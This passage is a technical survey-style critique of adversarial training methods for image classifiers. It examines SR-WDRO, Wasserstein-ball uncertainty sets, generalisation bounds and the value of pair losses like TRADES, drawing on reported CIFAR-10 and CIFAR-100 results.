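The adversarial strategies in the table were trained on attacks that changed both prices and variances. The gain is large when data are scarce and disappears when they are plentiful. The best radius also fell as the data grew, from 0.5 with 5,000 paths to 0.005 with 100,000. This fits the theory, because a larger sample lies closer to the true distribution, so a smaller ball around it is enough. The results were similar when He and colleagues changed the parameters of the price model by up to 10%. But they compared adversarial training only with conventional training, so we don't know how much a simpler remedy for overfitting, such as random noise, would have achieved. Adversarial training also took about ten times as long.

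For a test on market data, He and colleagues simulated training paths in two ways, with fixed parameters and with parameters drawn at random from a range. They then measured profit or loss on real share prices from 9 March 2020, scaled to start at 10:

| Training | Apple | Amazon | Berkshire Hathaway | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, conventional | −2.26 | −0.98 | −2.09 | −1.28 | −4.34 |
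| Fixed, adversarial | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.13 | −0.46 | −0.56 |
| Random, conventional | −0.83 | −0.85 | −0.28 | 0.03 | −0.22 |
| Random, adversarial | −0.74 | −0.86 | −0.29 | 0.20 | −0.14 |

Adversarial training reduced the loss for all five shares when the parameters were fixed. With random parameters, it helped for three and made almost no difference for Amazon and Berkshire Hathaway, so varying the simulated data had already provided much of the benefit. Each figure comes from a single price path, which makes the small differences in the last two rows hard to interpret.

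## Generalisation bounds and robust overfitting: SR-WDRO

Proponents of distributional training often claim that it generalises better than attacking each example separately, but they use "generalises" in three senses. It can mean a smaller gap between training and test accuracy under the same attack. It can mean robustness to attacks not used in training, such as the C&W attack, against which UDR-PGD did better than PGD training. Or it can mean transfer to another domain, such as from photos to sketches. Success in one sense doesn't imply success in the others. For instance, GLOT-DR's results on corrupted images and unfamiliar digits concern transfer, not the gap under attack.

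That gap can be large because of robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test data starts to fall soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit Rice, Wong and Kolter with drawing attention to the problem in 2020. The usual remedies, such as data augmentation, work no better than stopping training early. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in UDR, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten steps of PGD fell from a peak of 53.2% to a final 46.6%.

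### Why a Wasserstein ball still overfits

Liu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to sampling error, the difference between the training set and the distribution it came from. In principle, a Wasserstein ball can account for this error. If its radius is at least the distance between the training set and the true distribution, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss on new data. But adversarial training sets the radius to the attack size, usually 8/255, and a new photo normally differs from every training photo by far more than that.

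Suppose 10% of the training images are hard, such as partly hidden animals, while the true share is 15%. To correct the sample, the adversary must move 5% of the mass from easy images to hard ones. If the largest pixel difference between the easy and hard images is 0.5, the average move over all the mass is 0.025. A W_1 radius of 8/255, or 0.031, would allow this but leave only 0.006 for attacks. A W_∞ ball of the same radius would not allow the correction. The same correction needs a KL radius of only 0.011.

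### Separate budgets for attacks and sampling error

Statistically robust WDRO (SR-WDRO), the method of Liu and colleagues, therefore gives the adversary two budgets. Its uncertainty set contains every distribution Q for which some intermediate distribution Q₀ satisfies

W_r(P, Q₀) ≤ ε and KL( Q₀ ‖ Q ) ≤ γ

The adversary first attacks the training data within the Wasserstein budget ε, which gives Q₀. It then reweights Q₀ within the KL budget γ, which represents sampling error.

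Because Q₀ is the first argument of the KL divergence, Q can include images that are absent from Q₀. Putting a share m of Q's mass on them adds −log(1 − m) to the divergence, so at the default γ of 0.1 that share can reach 9.5%. The KL constraint also places no restriction on labels, so the exact adversary could put that mass on a picture of a cat labelled "truck".

The worst-case loss has a dual with two more unknowns than WRM's, here called a and h:

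inf over λ, a ≥ 0 and h ≥ max ℓ of { λε^r + E_P[ sup over x' of { a log( a/(h − ℓ(x')) ) + (γ − 1)a + h − λd(x, x')^r } ] }

Here a is the multiplier for the KL budget, and h must be at least the maximum loss over all inputs and labels. The clean input x appears only in the transport penalty, as in WRM.

Liu and colleagues also treat training as a game between the learner and the adversary. They prove that an optimal robust model exists if the parameter set is compact and the loss meets mild continuity and growth conditions. An equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, requires the loss to be convex in θ, which rules out ordinary deep networks.

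### How much data the bound needs

The main theorem bounds the adversarial loss on unseen data. For independent samples from a compact space, it gives the following inequality for all θ at once:

mean loss on the true distribution under pointwise attacks of size ε ≤ SR-WDRO loss on the training set at radius ε + σ

The probability that this holds is at least

1 − e^(−γn) · (4/δ)^m, with δ = ( σ/(D + 1) )^r

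Here n is the number of training examples, D is the largest distance between any two possible examples, and m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover all possible examples. The training radius must exceed the test radius by some σ > 0. Unlike WRM's certificate, the bound does not depend on the number of parameters, but it does depend on m, which can be large.

The guaranteed probability is positive only if γn > m log(4/δ). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so γn is 5,000 at the default setting. For order 1, as in the experiments, with σ = 2/255 and D = 1, δ is 1/255 and log(4/δ) is about 6.9, so m can be at most 721. Every possible image would then have to lie within one colour step, at every pixel, of one of at most 721 template images.

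Liu and colleagues reply that the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 is only about 26, far below its 3,072 pixel values. But covering a 26-dimensional cube of side 1 takes about 10^55 balls of the training radius σ, and it still takes 67 million at σ = 0.5, a radius useless for training. The bound is therefore uninformative for CIFAR-10, whatever network one trains. Including the labels makes the bound worse, because the large penalty for changing a label increases D.

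Another theorem extends the guarantee to other shifts, provided that no example moves further than ε. A change from photos to sketches moves examples much further than that.

### Reweighting the attacked examples

The exact loss is intractable, so Liu and colleagues approximate it with UDR's attack followed by a reweighting step. For each batch, the algorithm

1. attacks the images by raising their cross-entropy, with UDR's soft limit on distance, and updates λ;
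2. chooses weights p_i, summing to 1, that maximise Σ p_i ℓ(x̂_i, y_i) while keeping the KL divergence from equal weights to p within γ;
3. updates θ with the gradient of the weighted loss.

Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian in step 2 to zero gives weights proportional to 1/(h − ℓ_i), for some h above the highest loss in the batch. Examples with higher losses get more weight, but every example keeps some. If 90% of the examples in a batch have a loss of 1 and the other 10% have a loss of 3, a γ of 0.1 raises the weight on the high-loss examples from 10% to about 28%, and the weighted mean loss from 1.2 to 1.56.

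This approximation leaves out the new images that the exact adversary could add. The computed loss can therefore be lower than the loss in the theorem, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Like WRM, SR-WDRO trains only on a worst-case loss, which does not depend on the model's prediction on the clean image. Any improvement over UDR is therefore evidence for the larger uncertainty set, not for coupling clean and attacked examples.

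### Best and final accuracy

Liu and colleagues trained each model for 200 epochs with three random seeds and a budget of 8/255. Besides PGD training and UDR, they tested holistic robust training (HR), an earlier method by Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys. In this setting, HR amounts to PGD training with a similar KL reweighting. The table gives the best accuracy under ten-step PGD at any point in training, the final accuracy, and the gap in percentage points:

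| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.91% → 45.16% (7.75) | 29.37% → 21.87% (7.50) | 55.64% → 48.81% (6.83) |
| UDR | 53.23% → 46.60% (6.63) | 29.35% → 22.07% (7.28) | 55.82% → 49.01% (6.81) |
| HR | 51.23% → 47.32% (3.90) | 28.35% → 21.15% (7.20) | 52.45% → 48.45% (4.00) |
| SR-WDRO | 51.95% → 48.58% (3.36) | 28.95% → 23.09% (5.86) | 53.87% → 51.26% (2.61) |

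UDR's distributional attack alone reduced the gap between training and test data by only 1.1 points in the first column and by 0.2 points or less in the others. KL reweighting reduced it much more on CIFAR-10, with either PGD's attack or UDR's. On CIFAR-100, reweighting helped noticeably only with UDR's attack. These results don't support the claim that Wasserstein training by itself narrows the gap.

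SR-WDRO has the smallest gap between peak and final accuracy in every column, partly because its peak is lower. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, it peaked 1.3 points lower than UDR and ended 2.0 points higher. Anyone who saves the best checkpoint would do better with UDR, or even with PGD training. SR-WDRO's final accuracy is 4.7 points below UDR's peak.

SR-WDRO also had the highest final accuracy under AutoAttack, but UDR came second instead of HR. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, accuracy was 44.1% for SR-WDRO, 42.8% for UDR, 42.0% for HR and 41.6% for PGD training. The standard deviations over seeds were 0.2 to 0.4 points, so SR-WDRO's lead of 1.3 points over UDR is probably real. But in the GLOT-DR experiments, PGD training on a ResNet-18 reached 49.0% after only 110 epochs, about five points above SR-WDRO. The settings differed, but a gap this large suggests that stopping early improves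 robust accuracy more than the KL budget does.

The reweighting lowered natural accuracy from 84.8% with γ = 0 to 80.4% with γ = 0.2. It adds little training time, with each epoch taking 71.1 seconds compared with 70.5 for UDR and 63.1 for PGD training.

The theorem requires a training radius larger than the test radius. With a test radius of 8/255, training SR-WDRO at 10/255 raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 45.9%, and training at 12/255 raised it to 46.9%. Natural accuracy fell from 83.3% to 80.6% and 76.3%, respectively. PGD training also became more robust at the larger budgets, so the effect is not specific to SR-WDRO.

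A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative about coupling. With TRADES, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell only from 53.5% to 51.1%, a gap of 2.5 points. SR-WDRO had a larger gap and its final accuracy under attack was 2.5 points lower, while its natural accuracy was only 0.7 points higher. Comparing clean and attacked predictions may therefore reduce robust overfitting more than the KL budget does. However, TRADES also differs from PGD training in its attack and its clean cross-entropy, and ten-step PGD can overstate the robustness of a TRADES model. The result also does not favour a Wasserstein set, because UDR-TRADES had the same 2.5-point gap and ended only 0.1 points higher.

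### A second ball around auxiliary data

One can shrink the uncertainty set with more data instead of adding a KL budget. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024) do this for binary logistic regression in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*. They limit attacks pointwise by α and account for sampling error with a separate W_1 ball.

For a linear score w·x and a label y = ±1, the worst attack has a closed form, and the adversarial loss is

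log( 1 + exp( −y w·x + α‖w‖* ) )

where ‖·‖* is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. This loss is convex in w and changes at a limited rate in x. Selvi and colleagues can therefore rewrite training against the whole W_1 ball as a tractable convex problem.

A ball large enough to contain the true distribution also contains many implausible ones, which makes training too cautious. Selvi and colleagues therefore draw a second ball around an auxiliary dataset, such as synthetic data or data from another period, and let the adversary choose only from the overlap. If distributions were points on a line, with the training data at 0 and a radius of 0.3, the true distribution could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3. Auxiliary data at 0.4 with a radius of 0.2 would narrow the range to between 0.2 and 0.3.

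This works only if one can estimate how far the auxiliary source is from the true distribution. If the second radius is too small, the intersection may exclude the true distribution. The intersection also makes the problem NP-hard, even without attacks, so Selvi and colleagues solve a convex relaxation. They choose the radii mainly by cross-validation and report better results than the benchmark methods on standard datasets. Since the derivation relies on a convex loss, it gives no guarantee for deep networks. The loss also uses only the attacked input and the label.

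### When a lower loss means lower accuracy

Even a tight bound on the worst-case cross-entropy would not show which of two models is more robust, because ranking models by worst-case loss can give a different order from ranking them by worst-case error rate. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove that the two rankings agree for all finite datasets, positive radii and pairs of models only if the loss equals a positive constant times the error count, plus an offset that may depend on the label. Cross-entropy does not have this form, and neither do the hinge, logistic and DLR losses.

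A model that is always wrong can have a lower cross-entropy than one that is always right. Suppose every example is a cat and there are ten classes. On every input, model A gives "cat" a probability of 0.49 and "dog" 0.51, while model B gives "cat" 0.11 and each of the other nine classes about 0.099. Because these outputs never change, attacks have no effect on either model. A is always wrong with a cross-entropy of 0.71, and B is always right with a cross-entropy of 2.21, so robust training would select A. Le and colleagues prove that such reversals exist at every positive radius and every Wasserstein order, including infinity.

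Their theorems apply to every measurable scoring function, not just the networks that training is likely to produce. They also found a milder reversal among real CIFAR-10 networks, where one model had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than another under distributional attacks. The theorems cover losses computed from the attacked prediction and the label, so they don't directly apply to pair losses such as TRADES. Cross-entropy can still bound the error rate. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, so the error rate is at most the mean loss divided by 0.69. This bound is uninformative when the mean loss exceeds 0.69.

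Le and colleagues also built an attack that targets the error count directly. For each image, the attack follows gradients towards the most likely wrong classes until the prediction changes, then uses bisection to find a point close to the decision boundary. They then use a linear program to solve the knapsack problem of Ho-Nguyen and Wright, with estimated distances instead of exact ones.

The new attack is much stronger than W-PGD, the order-2 attack that Bai and colleagues used. It reduced accuracy to 25.2% on one CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, compared with 46.7% under W-PGD, and to 4.1% on one CIFAR-100 network, compared with 14.5%. W-PGD may have overstated robustness both before and after order-2 fine-tuning, so the gains that Bai and colleagues reported from it need retesting.

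### Generalisation bounds from 2026

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, bound the excess adversarial risk. This is how much worse a classifier fitted to the sample does against the adversary than the best classifier for the true distribution. Their bound is

excess risk ≤ 2 · max(2, L) · W_1(true distribution, sample)

where L depends on the transport cost. The adversary pays a smooth price for distance, such as (d/ε)^r with r > 1, and the loss is one minus the probability given to the correct class.

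The result covers the best classifier among all measurable functions, not a network trained by gradient descent. The bound is also far too loose for images. For inputs of dimension k ≥ 3, the bound on the expected excess risk shrinks only as n^(−1/k), the rate that also weakens Bai and colleagues' theorem on unseen data. A version for data of low intrinsic dimension improves the rate, but at dimension 26 and with 50,000 images it still gives a bound above 800, even though the excess risk can never exceed 1.

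Kim and Kwon also show why they avoid a hard limit on distance. In their example, three equally likely classes each occupy a single point, at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The adversary can move any point by up to 1, measured as the sum of the changes in the two coordinates. It can therefore move all three to (0, 0), where the best classifier can only guess and is wrong two times in three. If the third point starts slightly further left, the adversary can no longer merge it with either of the others, so a tiny change in the data halves the risk to one in three. A smooth transport cost removes such jumps. This is a theoretical argument for a finite-order Wasserstein adversary over a pointwise one, and it does not require a pair loss.

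Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, bounds how much a fixed model's loss can rise. Let Δ(t) be the largest rise in loss from moving any one training example by at most t. At order 1, the worst-case mean loss exceeds the clean mean loss by at most the smallest concave function lying above Δ, evaluated at ε. The loss need not be differentiable or have a bounded rate of change. If the loss counts errors and the nearest decision boundary is at distance η, then Δ jumps from 0 to 1 at η. The smallest concave function above it rises in a straight line to 1 at η, so the bound is ε/η for ε up to η. This matches the exact increase Ho-Nguyen and Wright found for small budgets.

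For deep networks, computing Δ exactly is often intractable, so Chu replaces it with a looser score computed layer by layer. This score can certify the worst-case loss around the training data, but extending the certificate to unseen data requires a radius of order n^(−1/k), the same slow rate as before. Chu also bounds how much adversarial training adds to a model class's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the class can fit random noise. This increase need not grow with the network's width or depth, but the full generalisation bound still includes the ordinary complexity, which is high for networks large enough to fit random labels.

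## What the joint distribution adds: the methods compared

Phan and colleagues argue for joint distributions in *Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness* on the grounds that a loss computed only from the worst-case distribution "certainly restricts" modelling capacity, the range of losses a formulation can express. Such a loss cannot include the KL divergence that TRADES uses between the predictions at a clean example x and its perturbed version x', or a term that involves a whole batch of clean and perturbed examples.

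### Swapping two examples

Suppose there are two classes, and two clean examples with the same label sit at 0 and 1, each with half the mass. The model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 at 0 and 0.6 at 1. One possible attack leaves both examples where they are, and another swaps their positions.

| | Both stay | Both swap |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial distribution | half at 0, half at 1 | half at 0, half at 1 |
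| Average distance moved | 0 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy on the adversarial data | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| KL from clean to adversarial prediction | 0 | 0.27 |

A worst-case-only loss, which depends only on x' and y, has the same average in both columns, but the KL term does not. No such loss can therefore match the KL term on every coupling, so the claim holds for pair losses.

The swap requires a move of 1, but image experiments usually allow a change of only 8/255 per colour value. If every two training images differ by more than 16/255 in at least one value, the boxes of allowed changes around them do not overlap, so each x' in a box can have come from only one clean image. Let n(x') be the training image nearest to x'. Then KL( f(n(x')) ‖ f(x') ) is a function of x' alone, and it equals the TRADES term on every attack that a pointwise adversary can make. This would be an impractical way to program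 the loss, but it shows that the restriction hardly applies to small pointwise attacks on a finite set of photos. The restriction does apply to a finite-order ball, which lets a small amount of mass move far, and to a continuous data distribution, whose boxes overlap.

Batch terms, such as the transport distance between the clean and the adversarial data, are different. This distance is zero in both columns, so it doesn't depend on the pairing. With the clean data fixed, it depends only on the adversarial distribution, but it cannot be an expected loss, because the expected loss of an equal mixture of two distributions is the average of their expected losses. An adversarial distribution with all its mass at 0 is at distance 1/2 from the clean data, and so is one with all its mass at 1. Their equal mixture is the clean distribution, so its distance is zero rather than the average, 1/2.

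GLOT-DR gets around this by treating a whole batch as one point, so the transport distance within the batch becomes an ordinary loss on that point. This allows a wider range of losses than UDR does.

### The same dual without a clean copy

Phan and colleagues also argue that the standard dual cannot accommodate a pair loss, because its inner search inherits a loss that depends only on the perturbed data. But one can let the loss depend on x from the start and maximise directly over couplings π with the clean distribution P as first marginal:

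V(ε) = sup over π with E_π[ c(x, x') ] ≤ ε of E_π[ ℓ(x, x', y) ]

As with a worst-case-only loss, adding the unspent budget at any transport price λ ≥ 0 gives

E_π[ ℓ ] ≤ λε + E_π[ ℓ(x, x', y) − λc(x, x') ] ≤ λε + E_P[ sup over x' of { ℓ(x, x', y) − λc(x, x') } ]

The right-hand side is UDR's dual, and the derivation never duplicates an image.

Equality needs three conditions: a positive budget, no charge for leaving an example in place, and a finite V(ε). Mixing two couplings mixes their average losses and costs in the same proportions, so V is a concave function of the budget. It is also nondecreasing. A straight line with some slope λ ≥ 0 therefore touches V at ε and lies above it everywhere else:

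V(t) ≤ V(ε) + λ(t − ε) for all t ≥ 0

For any coupling with average cost t, it follows that E_π[ ℓ − λc ] ≤ V(ε) − λε. The adversary can choose the best x' for each clean example separately, or come as close to the best as it likes. Hence

λε + E_P[ sup over x' of { ℓ(x, x', y) − λc(x, x') } ] ≤ V(ε)

Together with the upper bound, this proves equality. If the transport cost can be infinite, the search includes only finite-cost moves. The proof requires no continuity for a finite training set. For continuous data, it also needs a technical condition so that the best x' can be chosen as a measurable function of x.

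The swapping example provides a check. Let the adversary move mass only between 0 and 1, with distance as the cost and a budget of 0.1. Per unit of mass, moving from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the KL term and moving from 1 to 0 adds 0.31. The best attack spends the whole budget on the move from 1 to 0, for an average divergence of 0.031. The dual is the minimum over λ of

0.1λ + ½ max(0, 0.23 − λ) + ½ max(0, 0.31 − λ)

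which is also 0.031, at λ = 0.31.

The best attack here moves an example from a point where the model is unsure to one where it is confident and correct. An adversary that maximised cross-entropy would move mass the other way, from 0 to 1. So a formulation that allows more loss functions also allows some whose worst case doesn't reduce accuracy.

Bui and colleagues reach the same dual by storing the clean copy in the data. This is a convenient way to apply the standard theorem, but it doesn't cover any losses that the direct version can't. The wider range of losses comes from letting ℓ depend on x.

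The direct version works only if the budget limits the cost of the coupling. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* limits only the distance between the marginals. Its problem does not separate into one search per example, because the coupling that determines the loss may differ from the one that determines the distance. When the budget limits the coupling's cost, the standard problem and the pair-loss problem have duals of the same form and differ only in the function each search maximises.

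### Batch terms that the adversary cannot change

The global term in GLOT-DR's theorem is constant for the adversary, so anyone could add it to PGD training, TRADES or WRM. For domain adaptation, they would run the usual attack and then add the transport distance between the source and target images to the loss. The 2.4 points that the global term added on Office-31 are therefore evidence for aligning the two domains and don't depend on coupling clean images with perturbed ones.

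Even in the version for adversarial robustness, the global term affects the perturbations only indirectly, by changing the network. The local term, by contrast, depends on the pairing of clean and adversarial examples and also guides the search for perturbations. TRADES already had a term of this kind in 2019.

### The size of the network

Capacity more often refers to a network's size, which is separate from the range of losses. *Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) connects this kind of capacity to the Wasserstein radius that a model can tolerate. The paper studies in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Each task is a linear regression with its own vector of d weights, and the prompt contains N solved examples. The adversary can shift the distribution of these weight vectors within a W_2 ball of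 radius ρ.

Their main bound, which holds with high probability, is

worst-case risk ≤ ordinary risk + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + O(1/N)

Here m is the dimension of each attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tolerable radius grows at least in proportion to √m, so quadrupling the head dimension would at least double the tolerable shift.

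The result assumes a transformer with a single layer of linear attention, pretrained to its global optimum, and Gaussian inputs, noise and task weights. The ball contains distributions of regression tasks, not images, and the pretraining involves no adversary. The theorem therefore doesn't help in choosing between a pair loss and a worst-case-only loss.

Even within these assumptions, the √m law is doubtful. The term in ρ²/√N does not shrink as m grows, so the guaranteed radius must level off. With 16 examples, a tolerated risk increase of 1 and the paper's value of 1/2 for C₂, the bound guarantees no radius above 2.83 at any head size. More fundamentally, the optimal model, by the paper's lemma, performs ridge regression with a penalty that depends only on the noise and the spread of the task weights. Two models at that optimum make the same predictions whatever their head sizes, so it is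 hard to see how one could tolerate a larger shift than the other.

In experiments on synthetic regression tasks, the tolerable radius grew roughly as m^0.45, where m is the head size. It increased about twelvefold as m rose from 4 to 1,024, across five head sizes and with eight random seeds. Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 pretrained language models with up to 7 billion parameters, and they describe that evidence as qualitative.

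In Bui and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, replacing TRADES with UDR-TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy by less than 1 point on either ResNet18 or WideResNet-34-10. Moving TRADES from ResNet18 to WideResNet-34-10 raised it by nearly 5 points.

### The methods side by side

In this table, "order-2 fine-tuning" means the TRADES-type training that Bai and colleagues published in 2025. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, unless the entry names another dataset.

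| Method | Coupled data | Order of the ball | Where the clean data enters | Inner search | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | image and one attacked copy | infinity | centre of the box | PGD | 44.0% under AutoAttack in a second group's test |
| WRM | image and one attacked copy | 2, at a fixed price | transport penalty | gradient ascent | certificate for small perturbations; fewest errors of five methods under PGD on MNIST |
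| TRADES | image and one attacked copy | infinity | clean cross-entropy, KL term | PGD on the KL term | 4.3 over PGD training under several attacks, in a second group's test |
| Feature scattering | clean and attacked batches | infinity | attack only | PGD on a transport distance | large lead under PGD, reversed under stronger attacks |
| SAT | clean and attacked batches | infinity | batch transport term | PGD | 3.0 over PGD training under ten-step PGD; no lead under AutoAttack |
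| ADT | image and a density of copies | infinity | centre of the box; KL term optional | gradient ascent on the density's parameters | 2.3 over PGD training under several attacks |
| UDR | image and one attacked copy | 1, with a soft limit | clean cross-entropy; KL term in two versions | gradient ascent with a learned price | 0.5 to 0.9 under AutoAttack on a large network |
| GLOT-DR | image and several copies; batches | infinity | clean cross-entropy, local and global terms | SVGD | 2.4 over ME-ADA on unfamiliar digits, ten runs |
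| Order-2 fine-tuning | image and one attacked copy | 2 | clean cross-entropy, comparison of predictions | order-2 gradient steps | 7.5 and 9.7 under an order-2 attack, on two networks |
| SR-WDRO | image and one reweighted attacked copy | 1, plus a KL budget | transport penalty | UDR's attack, then reweighting | 1.3 over UDR in final AutoAttack accuracy, three seeds |

The last column cannot be used to rank the methods, because the attacks, networks and tasks differ from row to row. But the table shows that the more elaborate couplings add little robustness under strong attacks. Feature scattering lost its lead over PGD training, as did SAT and ADT under AutoAttack, and GLOT-DR was only as robust as TRADES.

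The table also separates two choices that arguments for joint distributions tend to treat as one. A method can compare each attacked prediction with the clean one in its loss, and it can let the images share an average budget. TRADES makes only the comparison, WRM and SR-WDRO use only the shared budget, and UDR-TRADES, UDR-MART and order-2 fine-tuning do both.

Bui and colleagues ran all four combinations of the PGD and TRADES losses with a hard box and with UDR's soft limit, which in practice stands in for the shared budget. Their AutoAttack results yield two estimates of each choice's effect, in percentage points:

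| Data and network | TRADES loss instead of PGD loss (hard box, soft limit) | Soft limit instead of hard box (PGD loss, TRADES loss) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 2.0, 2.2 | 1.1, 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 6.6, 5.1 | 2.3, 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 7.4, 5.9 | 2.6, 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 1.7, 1.5 | 0.9, 0.6 |

In every row, changing the loss produced larger gains than changing the limit, but on ResNet18 the TRADES loss also lowered natural accuracy by 2 to 6 points. On WideResNet natural accuracy rose slightly, but there the PGD loss lacked the clean cross-entropy, so the two losses differed in more than the comparison. Each figure comes from a single trained model.

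If pair losses and shared budgets reinforced each other, the soft limit should help TRADES more than it helps PGD training. It did so only on MNIST, where the difference was 0.2 points, or two of the 1,000 test images. In all three CIFAR comparisons it helped TRADES less. In order-2 fine-tuning the images actually share a budget, but there is no comparison with ordinary TRADES, so it can't serve as a second test.
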